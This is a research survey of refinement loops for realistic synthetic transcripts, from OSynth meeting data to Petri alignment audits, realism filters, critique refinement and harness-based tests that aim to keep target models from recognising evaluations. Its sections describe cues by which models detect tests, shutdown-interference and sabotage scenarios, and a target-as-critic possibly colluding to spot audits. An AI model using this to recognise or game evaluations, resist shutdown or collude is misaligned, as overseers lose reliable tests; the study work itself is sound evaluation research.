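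In the first round, Gemini picks the draft as synthetic. Its reasons are that Ines describes the team's own project to the team and that the mute line is a stock interruption. It tags the draft for expository dialogue and a banned trope. Opus cuts the explanation to "Still no keys" and deletes the mute line. The checklist also requires a detour, so Opus has Ravi ask whether this is the supplier that lost the door badges, and the team talks about badges for five turns. Then Ines returns to the keys, and Tom says he will call by Friday.

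Gemini picks the draft again in the second round. The detour had no effect, since Ines resumed where she had stopped, and the task still got an owner and a deadline in one clear sentence. The tags are harmless interruptions and explicit action items. In the next revision, the talk about badges runs on until somebody notices the time. Ines asks, "And the keys, are you...?" while Tom is packing up. He answers, "Yeah, Friday," and the conversation moves on to whether the room is free next week.

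Opus has to preserve all key information, and arguably it has. A reader can still tell that the keys are late and that Tom will deal with them by Friday, but now has to infer what Tom has agreed to do. This makes the passage a harder test for a note-taking program and its correct answer easier to dispute.

The OSynth pipeline extracts each meeting's decisions and tasks only after the loop has finished, so the answer key describes the revised meeting. This order matters if the rewriting adds tasks, as it may have done in the published sample, a one-to-one meeting between an engineering manager and a senior engineer that opens with "Hey. Failover." and continues in fragments. One task in its answer key is to check whether someone called Karol has moved Thursday's meeting to 2 or 2:30, and to tell someone called Hwang whether the engineer will attend in person. This looks like the closing logistics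 that the checklist requires, and neither Karol nor Hwang is on the company's organisation chart. The task may have been in Sonnet's first draft, but if the rewriting added it, the revisions made for realism changed the test's content as well as its style.

### The test on human readers

Porada and colleagues recruited people who work in meeting transcription, showed them pairs of excerpts side by side, and asked them to identify the synthetic one. The other excerpt came from a real meeting in either AMI or NOTSOFAR-1, a collection of recorded office meetings. Excerpts were 150 to 300 words long, and the two in a pair had similar lengths and generic speaker labels. Each reader first did three practice items, one with an OSynth excerpt, and got immediate feedback on each. The analysis includes the 24 readers who passed both attention checks.

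Readers identified the OSynth excerpt in 213 of 378 trials (56.3%). As a control, the trials also included meetings that Claude Haiku had written without the refinement process, and readers identified those in 43 of 54 trials (79.6%). With people as the discriminator, the realism win rate was therefore 43.7% for OSynth and 20.4% for the control. If the two kinds of excerpt were equally recognisable, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times.

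The result doesn't show how much of the 23-point gap is due to the loop. Sonnet wrote the OSynth drafts and Opus revised them, and both are larger models than Haiku. Sonnet had also rewritten the drafts once before Gemini saw them. A stronger writer, the first rewrite and the loop could each account for some of the gap. Testing Sonnet's original drafts, and the same drafts after the first rewrite but before the loop, as controls would separate these effects. If readers could identify the rewritten drafts only 57% of the time, for example, the rounds with Gemini would have made almost no difference that readers could notice.

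Another difficulty is that each reader saw only about 5% to 10% of a meeting, since an average OSynth meeting has about 2,900 words. The loop mostly edits features that span a whole meeting, such as its arc, abandoned topics and ending. A reader can't tell from 200 words whether a dropped topic will come back twenty minutes later, so whole OSynth meetings might be easier to recognise than the excerpts. However, the control excerpts were equally short, and readers usually recognised them. Haiku's meetings evidently have tells that show within 300 words, while OSynth's have fewer or subtler ones.

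Even at this length, readers did better than chance. Treating all 378 answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 61% around 56.3%, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because each reader gave about sixteen answers. When readers were right, their reasons included over-explained agendas, very little overlapping speech, and unusually clean changes of topic. Over-explanation and clean topic changes are close to faults on Gemini's list, so the loop at best reduced these problems without eliminating them.

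### GPT-5.4 on whole meetings

In a separate check, Porada and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 one complete meeting transcript at a time, 50 from AMI and 50 from OSynth, and asked whether it was real or synthetic. GPT-5.4 correctly labelled all 50 real meetings but only 9 of the 50 synthetic ones, for an overall accuracy of 59%.

The 18% is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because GPT-5.4 called 91 of the 100 transcripts real and so would have missed most synthetic meetings of almost any quality. Porada and colleagues point out this bias and treat the check as consistent with the human test rather than as independent proof.

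The other nine answers suggest that GPT-5.4 could tell the two groups apart to some extent, because every meeting it called synthetic was synthetic. If its answers had nothing to do with the truth, all nine would be correct only about one time in 760. It seems to have answered "synthetic" only when the evidence was strong. A graded score, such as the probability of each answer, would show whether it also rated the other 41 synthetic meetings as more likely to be synthetic than the real ones. Its perfect record on the real meetings is hard to interpret, because it may have seen AMI in training.

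### Comments, and whether they are correct

OSynth's discriminator returns a verdict, tags and reasons in one reply. *The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025) used a simpler form of feedback, a yes-or-no verdict with comments on each response, to produce training data for a small therapy model. Mistral-Large wrote both sides of 100 therapy sessions, each 25 turns long. DeepSeek-Chat checked the patient's responses for consistency and realism, and the therapist's for coherence, suitability and faithfulness to the method of therapy. If a response needed revision, Mistral-Large regenerated it using DeepSeek's comments.

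This catches a patient who contradicts an earlier answer, but no step checks whether the session as a whole is too tidy. It is also hard to tell how much the comments helped, because Tahir did not compare the sessions with versions written without feedback, and afterwards rated all 100 by hand and kept the best 50. The ratings measured empathy and faithfulness to the therapy, so they are not evidence of realism.

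Comments can also be wrong. *EMSDialog*, which turns ambulance reports into dialogue, is unusual in measuring how often this happens. Its style checker is a language model given examples of real dialogue and a set of rules written by an ambulance professional. In a manual check of its critiques on 43 scenarios, 77% were correct. Of the incorrect ones, 57% cited a real rule that the dialogue had not broken, 27% described a real fault but cited the wrong rule, and 16% cited a rule that did not exist. One of the invented rules required the dispatcher to give exact scene details in the first turn.

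If errors are independent, a round of three critiques has about a 54% chance of including at least one that is wrong, and the generator may then change a passage that was fine. The 77% also covers only the critiques the checker made, so the number of faults it missed is unknown.

*EMSDialog* checks facts and the order of topics with programs instead of a language model. One program extracts medical terms from the report and the dialogue, then lists those that are missing from the dialogue or have no source in the report. In a test with planted errors, it found about 86% of the invented terms and 85% of the missing ones. Such feedback specifies exactly what the generator should add or remove, but it only works for requirements that a program can check. Comparing lists of terms would not show that a meeting sounds too orderly, for example.

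### Separate critics, advisers and revisers

Another option is to use separate components for judging and advising. *Critic–Adviser–Reviser Cyclic Refinement* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) does this for synthetic medical records, which are documents rather than conversations. A critic checks one criterion at a time, such as whether the chief complaint includes when the symptoms began. If the record fails, an adviser writes a specific instruction for fixing it, and a reviser makes the change.

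The researchers removed each role in turn. Quality fell every time, and it fell most without the critic or the reviser. Without the critic, the adviser suggested changes for every criterion, including those the record already met. Without the adviser, the reviser received only a list of unmet criteria, but quality fell less. Knowing which parts to leave alone therefore seems to matter more than detailed advice, and this makes the false alarms in *EMSDialog* more worrying.

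Ning and colleagues also compared their method with Self-Refine, in which the same 7-billion-parameter model checked all the section and document criteria together and then revised. Self-Refine raised the completeness score only from 77.1% to 78.3%, while their method, which used separate roles, reached 91.2%. Their method also made many more calls to the model, which may explain part of the advantage. The scoring model used the criteria that the critic had enforced, although four clinicians mostly agreed with it. A small model may benefit more than Opus would from checking one criterion at a time, so the result doesn't show that OSynth's long checklist is a mistake.

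Their method has one stage that OSynth lacks. Before correcting individual records, it compares the whole collection with statistics from real records, including patients' ages and sexes and how often particular symptoms and treatments appear. Statistical programs serve as the critic and adviser in this stage, measuring the differences and selecting the records whose revision would reduce them most.

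A similar stage could correct the shortage of recaps described earlier. OSynth's prompts ban closing recaps from every meeting, and Gemini cannot detect the shortage because it is given only one synthetic meeting at a time. A critic for the whole collection could count how many recaps are missing, and a reviser could add them.

### Examples instead of comments

The generator can also improve without receiving any comments. *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models* (Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to build a dataset called Synthetic-Persona-Chat. The generator wrote several candidate conversations between two people with given profiles, using five existing conversations as examples. A critic removed any that were toxic or contradicted the profiles, then compared the rest in pairs on qualities such as depth and kept the best,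 which were added to the examples for the next round. The losing drafts were not revised, and only the generator's examples changed between rounds.

After each round, human judges compared 200 of the synthetic conversations with human-written ones for the same profiles. The judges could mark either conversation, both, or neither as machine-written. Jandaghi and colleagues called this a Turing test and counted a loss when the judges marked only the synthetic one.

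| Round | Synthetic conversation picked (loss) | Human conversation picked (win) | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2% | 30.1% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |

Losses fell by about half over the three rounds, but they rose slightly in the second, and the number of ties varied widely. Excluding ties, the judges were right in 36% of pairs in the first round, 27% in the second and 20% in the third. This trend is steadier, but it starts well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that from the first round on, the judges more often picked the human conversation as the machine's.

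The human conversations were a poor standard of realism. They came from Persona-Chat, an earlier collection in which people played assigned characters, and Jandaghi and colleagues note that the participants tended to copy words from their profiles. A synthetic conversation could therefore win by being smoother than awkward role-play. Their critic encouraged this because it selected conversations for quality, not for whether they seemed real. In a sample from the collection, two strangers exchange lists of favourite bands, one replies, "Those are all great bands too! I love them too," and they end by arranging to go skiing together. Jandaghi and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it cannot produce realistic conversations of low quality, because it assumes fluent speakers, a consistent flow and no interruptions.

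## Refining each turn of a live test

The OSynth loop revises a complete meeting transcript. In an audit, the model under test (the target) writes part of the transcript, so the auditor cannot draft its fifth message until the target has answered the fourth. If the fourth message contains a tell, the target's answer may already reflect it. The auditor therefore has to improve each action before sending it.

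### How a Petri audit grows

Petri began at Anthropic, and Meridian Labs now develops it with a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which comes with more than 170 specifications. Many are no longer than a paragraph, and the auditor has to invent the rest.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor plans a scenario, writes a system prompt for the target, declares the tools the scenario needs and sends a first user message. The target replies, often by calling one of the tools. No code runs behind these tools, so the auditor reads the call and makes up a result. The exchange continues until the auditor ends it or reaches a limit, 30 turns by default. A third model then scores the transcript on dimensions such as how concerning the target's behaviour was and whether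 the target showed awareness of being tested.

Suppose a specification calls for checking whether the target, a coding assistant, will obey an instruction not to change the tests. The auditor writes the target's system prompt and a message from a developer whose build has failed. The target requests a list of files, so the auditor invents a project. The target opens one of the files, and the auditor has to invent code that fits the list. A few turns later, the target may search for a function that one invented file uses but no other contains.

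Petri also lets the auditor roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The auditor remembers the discarded branch, but the target does not. Kissane and colleagues tried using this to remove signs of a test. They told the auditor to watch for remarks about being tested, return to a point before the remark, and rewrite its own message. Such remarks became rarer in the final branches, but the researchers abandoned the method. One weakness is that the auditor stops rewriting as soon as the target makes no remark, when the new message may be more realistic or the target may still suspect a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own audits, and they report test awareness separately for the last branch, for any branch and on average.

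### The realism filter

In January 2026, Anthropic added a realism filter to Petri that checks the auditor's actions before the target sees them. Meridian Labs' *Approvals* describes the current version. Whenever the auditor proposes a system prompt, a user message or a tool result, a discriminator reads it together with the specification, the conversation so far and the list of the target's tools, and scores it from 0 to 1. By default, an action that scores 0.6 or more goes to the target. If it scores lower, the auditor is told what gave the test away and how to fix it, and tries again.

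The usual faults are small details, such as placeholder names like "Acme Corp", suspiciously round numbers, tool output with none of the clutter of real software, and any mention of testing or monitoring. In the coding example, the auditor might propose a log in which exactly 1,000 tests ran and one failed. The filter could score this at 0.4 and flag the round number and the tidy layout. A second version with 1,038 tests and two warnings about outdated libraries might score 0.7 and pass. The loop then ends, even if a third version would have been better.

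The filter is off by default, and two of its other defaults weaken it. The auditor's model scores its own text unless the user names a separate model. The filter also approves an action when the discriminator returns no valid score or, according to Meridian Labs' changelog, refuses to answer. This keeps an audit from crashing, but refusals are probably most common when the content is most harmful, so the filter may not screen actions in the audits where suspicion is highest.

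Anthropic tested the filter alongside a second remedy, rewriting the specifications by hand. When a specification is vague, the auditor has to fill in the details and often does so badly. The researchers added background, varied the names and places, removed language implying that nobody was watching, and moved opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation. They then audited ten target models with two auditors and had three models judge each transcript.

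On Claude models, the median relative fall in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the filter alone, 21.7% with the rewritten specifications alone and 47.3% with both. These falls are shares of the starting rate, so if a model had remarked on being tested in 20 of 100 audits, a 47.3% fall would leave 10 or 11. If the two remedies worked independently, the filter would leave 62.8% of the awareness and the new specifications would leave 78.3% of that, for a combined fall of about 51%. The observed fall is close to this, so the two remedies seem to remove mostly different cues, although medians across models need not multiply exactly.

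The researchers had revised Petri by looking for explicit remarks about testing, and the results also measure those remarks. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness of testing to have fallen too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Some targets also missed the subtler opportunities for misbehaviour.

### Cues from the task and from the environment

Some suspicious details are part of the test, so the filter must keep them. Many specifications deliberately give the target unusual authority, sensitive information or conflicting goals. Anthropic follows Souly and colleagues in treating these as cues from the task. The filter can remove cues from the environment, such as an implausible user, contradictory tool results or an obviously planted temptation. Its discriminator reads the specification so that it can distinguish the two kinds of cue.

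The boundary between the task and the environment is often unclear, and Anthropic reports that the filter sometimes intervenes too much and sometimes too little. Suppose the specification requires the target to come across a colleague's password. The password is part of the task, but a file called "passwords.txt" at the top of the project is part of the environment. The auditor can make the test look less staged, without changing what it tests, by putting the password in an old configuration file. But if the auditor hides it so well that the target never opens the file, the target never faces the situation the specification requires.

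Souly and colleagues argue that cues from the task do not always matter. If the same tasks appear equally often in tests and in real use, a target that finds them suspicious will be just as suspicious of real users, and the test will still predict its behaviour. This argument is reasonable for tests with harmful requests, which real users do make, but much weaker for situations that models have probably never encountered outside a test, where many of the most serious risks arise.

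Improving the environment can still help in such cases. Souly and colleagues built their simulated coding assistant by intercepting the requests that Claude Code sends and copying its tools and context management. In scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage, Sonnet 4.5 judged the result less test-like than ordinary Petri 74% of the time, though it could still tell these audits from real use.

The environment has two parts, the simulated tools and the simulated user. Ahlqvist and colleagues never saw a target remark, unprompted, that the user might be an AI, so they didn't ask their discriminator about the user. Simulated users may still be unconvincing, since Kissane and colleagues found unrealistic user behaviour among a judge's reasons for picking out audits.

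### Critique refinement, step by step

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues introduced critique refinement, which chooses between versions of each of the auditor's turns instead of applying the filter's threshold.

1. The auditor writes a candidate for its next action. This candidate is the first champion.
2. A copy of the target acts as critic. It reads the specification, the conversation as the target has seen it and the candidate, and advises how to make the action look more like real use.
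3. The auditor revises the action with this advice in view.
4. Another copy of the target acts as selector. It reads the conversation with each of the two versions attached, and picks the one that seems to come from real use. The winner is the new champion.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Several such chains can run in parallel. Their champions then meet in a single-elimination bracket, and the overall winner goes to the target.

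In the coding example, the first candidate is the tidy log with one failure. The critic advises adding timings, file paths and the error message that a failing test would print. The auditor adds them, and the selector prefers the new version. In the second round, the critic asks for more clutter, and the auditor adds forty lines of warnings about a library that the project doesn't use. The selector prefers the previous version, which remains champion. In OSynth, each revision replaces the last one whether or not it is better.

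Ahlqvist and colleagues had to correct several habits of the auditor. After winning a comparison, it tended to make only minimal changes, so they prompt it to keep revising. It also tended to overreact to a single critique, so the prompt describes the advice as a signal from a model with less information about the audit. After each turn, they delete the critiques and losing versions from the auditor's context and keep only the winning action. This keeps the context short, but the auditor may repeat a mistake that a critic corrected on the previous turn.

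The name of each setting gives its size. In "cr2bo4", cr2 stands for two rounds of critique and refinement, and bo4 for the best of four parallel chains. With I rounds and N chains, one turn of the audit requires

$$\underbrace{N(1+I)}_{\text{versions}} \;+\; \underbrace{NI}_{\text{critiques}} \;+\; \underbrace{NI + (N-1)}_{\text{comparisons}} \;+\; \underbrace{1}_{\text{target's reply}}$$

calls to a model. The comparisons are one per round in each chain, plus the N − 1 matches of the bracket. For cr2bo4 this comes to 12 versions, 8 critiques, 11 comparisons and one reply, or 32 calls. A standard audit needs two.

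The critic and selector are copies of the target because the test must seem realistic to that particular model, and models differ in what they find suspicious. The drawback is that the model under test helps to write its own test. As critic, it could deliberately recommend a detail that would help it recognise audits as the target. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this. They expect that such collusion would be discoverable with current models, but they didn't test for it.

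### The experiment with 149 specifications

The main experiment started from the 181 specifications in Petri 2.0. Ahlqvist and colleagues removed 32, mostly because they triggered content filters or needed features that the researchers had switched off. They turned off rollback, for example, so that each audit produced a single transcript. Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout, with up to 30 turns per audit. Each target then compared its own audits with real transcripts, 20 from WildChat and 20 from Claude Code.

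| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, cr2bo4 | Cost per audit, standard | Cost per audit, cr2bo4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The costs come from a sample of 50 specifications and are corrected for a fault in how the researchers' code reused stored prompts. Refined audits cost 18 to 29 times as much as standard ones. This exceeds the sixteenfold rise in calls per turn, probably in part because the refined audits ran for more turns. At these prices, one pass through all 149 specifications with Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $2,900 instead of $140.

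With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, an average audit went from beating about 4 of the 40 real transcripts to beating about 10, so Sonnet 4.6 still identified the audit in roughly three pairings out of four. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so more than nine times out of ten. Part of the remaining gap must come from the scenarios, since real conversations about harmful subjects also lose most of their comparisons with ordinary ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues didn't measure how often real transcripts of equally alarming situations would win, so the size of that part is unknown.

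The selector and the final judge are the same model, so the improvement might be specific to that model's judgments. Swapping the judges, as described earlier, did not remove the improvement on coding audits. One of the researchers also read 65 transcripts that at least one judge model had flagged for remarks about testing, and rated how aware the target seemed of being tested, mostly without knowing which method had produced them. Across 52 matched pairs of a standard and a refined audit, the refined one had the lower rating in 31, the higher in 4 and the same in 17. The analysis counted the target as unaware in any paired transcript that no judge had flagged, so the result depends on the judges not having missed any clear cases.

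The audits also followed their specifications less closely, but the win rate still rose on those specifications where adherence had hardly changed.

### Spending the same money on more attempts

An auditor with twenty times the budget could simply try more often. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this on 50 specifications by allowing rollbacks again, raising the limit from 30 turns to 235 and preventing the auditor from stopping early. Audits of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then had medians of eight, nine and five branches, respectively. After correcting for stored prompts, these audits cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as cr2bo4.

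If a researcher scores nine branches against the same real transcripts and reports the highest score, that score will be partly luck. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore used half of the comparisons to choose the most realistic branch and the other half to score it, then averaged the results over every way of dividing the comparisons in half.

| Target | Standard audit | Best branch, scored on the comparisons that chose it | Best branch, scored on the other half | cr2bo4 |
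|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

For Sonnet 4.6, choosing among branches produced a real gain, though a smaller one than refinement did. For the other two targets, almost all of the apparent gain was luck. Any loop that produces several transcripts and keeps the one its discriminator scores highest would need the same correction for luck.

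Each new branch is another sample from an auditor with the same habits, whereas the auditor can use a critique to fix a particular fault in the next version while keeping earlier repairs. This probably explains much of the difference, but the chosen branches were also three to five times as long as standard audits, which gave the auditor more chances to contradict itself. A fairer test would run several separate 30-turn audits and choose among them.

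The branch with the most concerning behaviour scored higher for such behaviour than the refined audit did, although it was much less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues conclude that running more branches works better for drawing out misbehaviour from current models, which rarely seem to game their tests, and that refinement works better if gaming is the worry.

### Real prompts, tools and code

The auditor can copy a real project instead of inventing a convincing one. Kissane and colleagues filled a directory with system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use, added an index and some advice on using them, and gave the auditor tools to search and copy from it. They then ran 50 audits in which Sonnet 4.5 had to repair a program without changing its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. In this setting, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real prompts and tools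 helped substantially even without the codebases.

That figure is higher than any that cr2bo4 reached on the 149 specifications, but the two are not comparable because the models and the real transcripts were different. The scenarios were also ordinary debugging jobs, for which the researchers had supplied matching code, including a real Matplotlib bug for the scenario about plotting. With less relevant code, the win rate was slightly lower. The auditor could often use part of a loosely related codebase, but it was also more likely to ignore it and go back to inventing everything.

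The judge flagged audits as too clean much less often, and it also flagged the user's behaviour and artificial pressure less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a richer environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of. A copied project has hundreds of details that the auditor could contradict, far more than an invented project with three files, and the auditor still has to work out what each command would do to them.

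Real material helped far less when the task itself was suspicious. In one scenario, the target learned that its operators were about to shut it down and replace it, and it had the means to interfere. With real prompts and code, the win rate against a mixture of real transcripts was still close to zero. Rewriting the specification so that the situation arose within a detailed research project raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material raised it to 19.3%. As a check, Kissane and colleagues ran three routine programming tasks with nothing at stake, and the real material helped every time. The sample was small, with three audits per task and method, but the results support the view that real material makes the environment more realistic without making the task less suspicious.

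Conversations without tools contain no code or system output to copy. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* instead tested a tool for writing natural user messages. The tool called Llama 3.1 405B, a model without chat training, to imitate the style of many real user messages. The judge then cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of audits, down from 21%, but it still cited harmful subjects and neat narrative arcs, and whole audits were no harder to recognise.

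This result is also relevant to critique refinement, because the critic sees the whole conversation so far but is instructed to advise only on the next action. Each action might look natural while the conversation still escalates too neatly. Refined audits do build up more slowly than standard ones, so the method has some effect on structure, but no step plans how the whole conversation will develop.

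### Running the target inside a real coding tool

A model working as a coding agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives it a system prompt and tools and inserts reminders as it works. Copies of these pieces can contain mistakes. The other technique from Ahlqvist and colleagues, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the target inside the real harness and intercepts the traffic between the two. Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. The auditor still writes the user's messages and makes up the tool results, so it can refine both as before.

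On 24 coding specifications (12 originals and 12 rephrasings), DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained only one or two percentage points each, too little to be statistically significant with so few specifications. DISH did better than both the realism filter and the directory of real material. Combining DISH with four rounds of refinement gave the best result for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. DISH alone did not reduce remarks about being tested, but adding refinement did.

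The judge reads the system prompt and tool definitions along with the conversation, so the gains might have come only from its recognising real ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this by removing that material from the transcripts before judging. The gains remained for most targets, which suggests that the harness had also made the conversation more realistic. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the gain disappeared, so it had come mostly from the authentic prompt and tools.

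The combination worked less well on ordinary tasks. The re-creations of 50 real coding sessions had the following win rates against all 50 originals.

| Target | Standard Petri | Refinement, four rounds | DISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 51.4% | 44.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | 21.8% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 27.1% | 29.0% |

Combining the two methods scored lower than standard Petri for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and higher for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In the stricter comparison, where the judge saw each re-creation only next to its own original, the combination beat standard Petri for all four targets but did not consistently beat the better single method.

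Ahlqvist and colleagues have no firm explanation, but their follow-up on Opus 4.7 suggests that the choice of auditor matters. In the stricter comparison, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 16% when GPT-5.4 was the auditor, and lowered it from 22% to 13% when Opus 4.7 was. A real harness may make tool results harder to invent, because its tools return output in exact formats that the target knows well. This would fit the rise in inconsistent results that Kissane and colleagues saw with real codebases. But each figure is based on 50 tasks, so some of the variation is probably noise.

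### Continuing a real session

The auditor has less to invent if the conversation begins with real turns. LURE, a method that Ivanov and Africa published in 2026, replays a recorded session of an agent at work and adds a single test request at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues say LURE's realism approaches that of genuine conversations. Williams and colleagues simulate deployment without inventing any request, by having the new model answer only messages that real users have already sent.

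In Lim and Neo's continuation audits, a model first reads a real coding session and looks for a natural place to interrupt it, given the behaviour the audit is meant to test. The auditor then takes over for up to three exchanges, continuing in the user's tone and inventing messages and tool results as in Petri. The judges read the real opening for context but score only what the target does after it.

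Lim and Neo ran 900 such audits, using 100 public sessions, three targets and three specifications. No target stated that it was being tested, but in five audits the target seemed unsure. In one of these, Kimi K3 raised the possibility that a locked file was a "test/sandbox mechanism". The scan that found these five also flagged one of the 100 original sessions, so the targets showed suspicion no more often than in real use. The auditor was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, and the pipeline had no refinement loop. Starting from a real session therefore seems to remove much of the need for critique refinement.

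It may also introduce a new giveaway, because Claude had written the agent's side of every opening and none of the three targets was a Claude model. A target could notice that the earlier replies were not its own and behave differently, and the scan would miss this because it checked only whether the target suspected a test. The auditor also had no access to the project's actual files, so it could still contradict them.

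The larger restriction on such audits is that few public sessions lead naturally to some of the situations an auditor might want to test, such as an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Lim and Neo chose situations that ordinary programming might lead to, such as a locked file or a colleague's credentials within reach, and even then the target sometimes finished without encountering the temptation. Anthropic has started some audits from selected internal sessions, but outside researchers have no such records, and for the rarest situations an auditor still has to invent most of the transcript.

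## When the loop stops, and what stopping shows

The loops described so far stop when the discriminator accepts a draft or when a set number of rounds has passed. Either ending might be called convergence, but the word covers three different events. Write x_t for the draft after t rounds, D for the discriminator's score, d for a measure of how much two texts differ, and P and Q for the distributions of real and synthetic transcripts. Then the three events are

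$$\text{acceptance: } D(x_t)\ge\theta \qquad \text{stability: } d(x_t,x_{t+1})<\varepsilon \qquad \text{match: } Q=P$$

Acceptance and stability are properties of a single transcript, but a match between P and Q depends on the whole collection. A generator could produce the same accepted, stable meeting a thousand times without achieving a match. A refinement loop does not compare its collection of transcripts with a real one. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) estimates the actual difference between P and Q by extracting the user's goal from each real conversation, having a simulated user pursue the same goal, and comparing the two collections.

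The convergence proof for adversarial networks doesn't close this gap, because it requires a discriminator that is optimal at every step, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes. A discriminator with limited capacity isn't optimal even after training, and *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that with such a discriminator, the usual training objectives cannot force the generator's output to be diverse, even if the discriminator gets more examples.

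Experiments with simulated shoppers show how much acceptance depends on the judge. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a discriminator trained on conversations from a prompted simulator identified only 4% of a fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated, though these still differed statistically from human ones on most measures. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations identified 98% of the prompted ones.

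### Acceptance in the first round

In early versions of the OSynth loop, one Claude model wrote the meetings, revised them and judged them. Porada and colleagues found that it typically declared a draft indistinguishable from a real meeting in the first round, so the loop ended before any revision. The drafts still had the signs of synthetic text that the loop was meant to remove. When Gemini judged the drafts instead, it flagged these signs and accepted drafts only after several rounds of edits.

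A model may rate its own transcripts as realistic because it writes and judges them using the same assumptions about how meetings go. Studies of answer quality offer some support. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did.

Claude may also have been a lenient judge of everyone's drafts. *DistressBench* (2026) separates leniency from favouritism in three judges of crisis-support conversations. Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favour its own family by a wide margin, but it gave all models high scores, and this preference disappeared after correcting for that. Porada and colleagues' switch to Gemini changed both the family and the individual judge, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. To test them, Claude could judge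 Gemini's drafts and Gemini could judge its own.

A model that judges its own transcripts doesn't always accept them easily. In the experiment with 149 specifications, Sonnet 4.6 was always the auditor. When it was also the target and judge, it still picked out the standard audits in 90% of pairings. Many of those audits had alarming content that could give them away, whereas in an office meeting only the style is suspicious.

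### How many rounds to allow

Porada and colleagues limited the loop to five rounds to control cost. In trial runs with ten rounds, some meetings still had edits accepted after the fifth. A corpus made this way can therefore include transcripts that reached the limit without passing, and some of these may have improved with more rounds.

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the value of extra rounds more systematically, using 50 specifications with Sonnet 4.6 as the target. They varied depth (the number of rounds of critique and revision) separately from breadth (the number of candidates written in parallel). Sixteen rounds raised the realism win rate from 9% to 34%. Choosing the best of up to eight parallel candidates, with no critiques, barely raised it. Combining the two gave slower gains than depth alone but kept the audits closer to their specifications.

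A simple example shows why depth helps more. Suppose a draft can contain five tells, and the generator produces each one 80% of the time. The chance that a draft has none is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and the best of eight drafts would usually still have two or three. But if a critic names one tell per round and the generator removes it, five rounds are enough to remove them all. Ahlqvist and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms.

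The model assumes that the critic identifies a real tell each time and that the repair doesn't add another. In practice, the win rate levels off, at a different value for each target. In the version that ranks drafts by token probabilities, it rose from 66% to 82% for Haiku 4.5, from 12% to 39% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 3% to 12% for Opus 4.7. Perhaps later revisions add about as many tells as they remove, or the remaining tells are part of the scenario, which the auditor cannot change without abandoning the test.

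A loop can stop making much progress long before its transcripts pass for real. Opus 4.7 still identified the audit in 88% of pairings by the time further rounds had stopped helping much.

The choice of measure affects when a loop seems finished. For all three targets, spoken remarks about being tested had almost vanished after four rounds. But Sonnet 4.6's win rate was about 29% by then and later reached 39%, so a researcher who counted only remarks would have stopped too early.

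### Passing by luck

A loop that asks for a verdict every round gives a poor draft several chances to pass. Suppose a draft that hasn't improved passes by luck 10% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five rounds is

$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41$$

Over ten rounds, the chance of a lucky pass is 65%. If two independent judges must both accept the draft, the chance is 1% per round and about 5% over five rounds.

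The assumed 10% is reasonable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. This was a hard test because the pairs were close in quality. Inconsistency also varied widely between pairs. About 30% always got the same verdict, while 28% got the minority verdict more than a fifth of the time.

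This unevenness lowers the number of lucky passes. If half of all poor drafts have a 20% chance of passing each round and the other half never pass, the average chance is still 10%, but only 34% pass within five rounds. If one draft in ten always passes and the others never do, the share that passes stays at 10% however many rounds there are. Drafts that always pass are a different problem, because the judge misses their tells every time and rerunning the judge won't reveal them.

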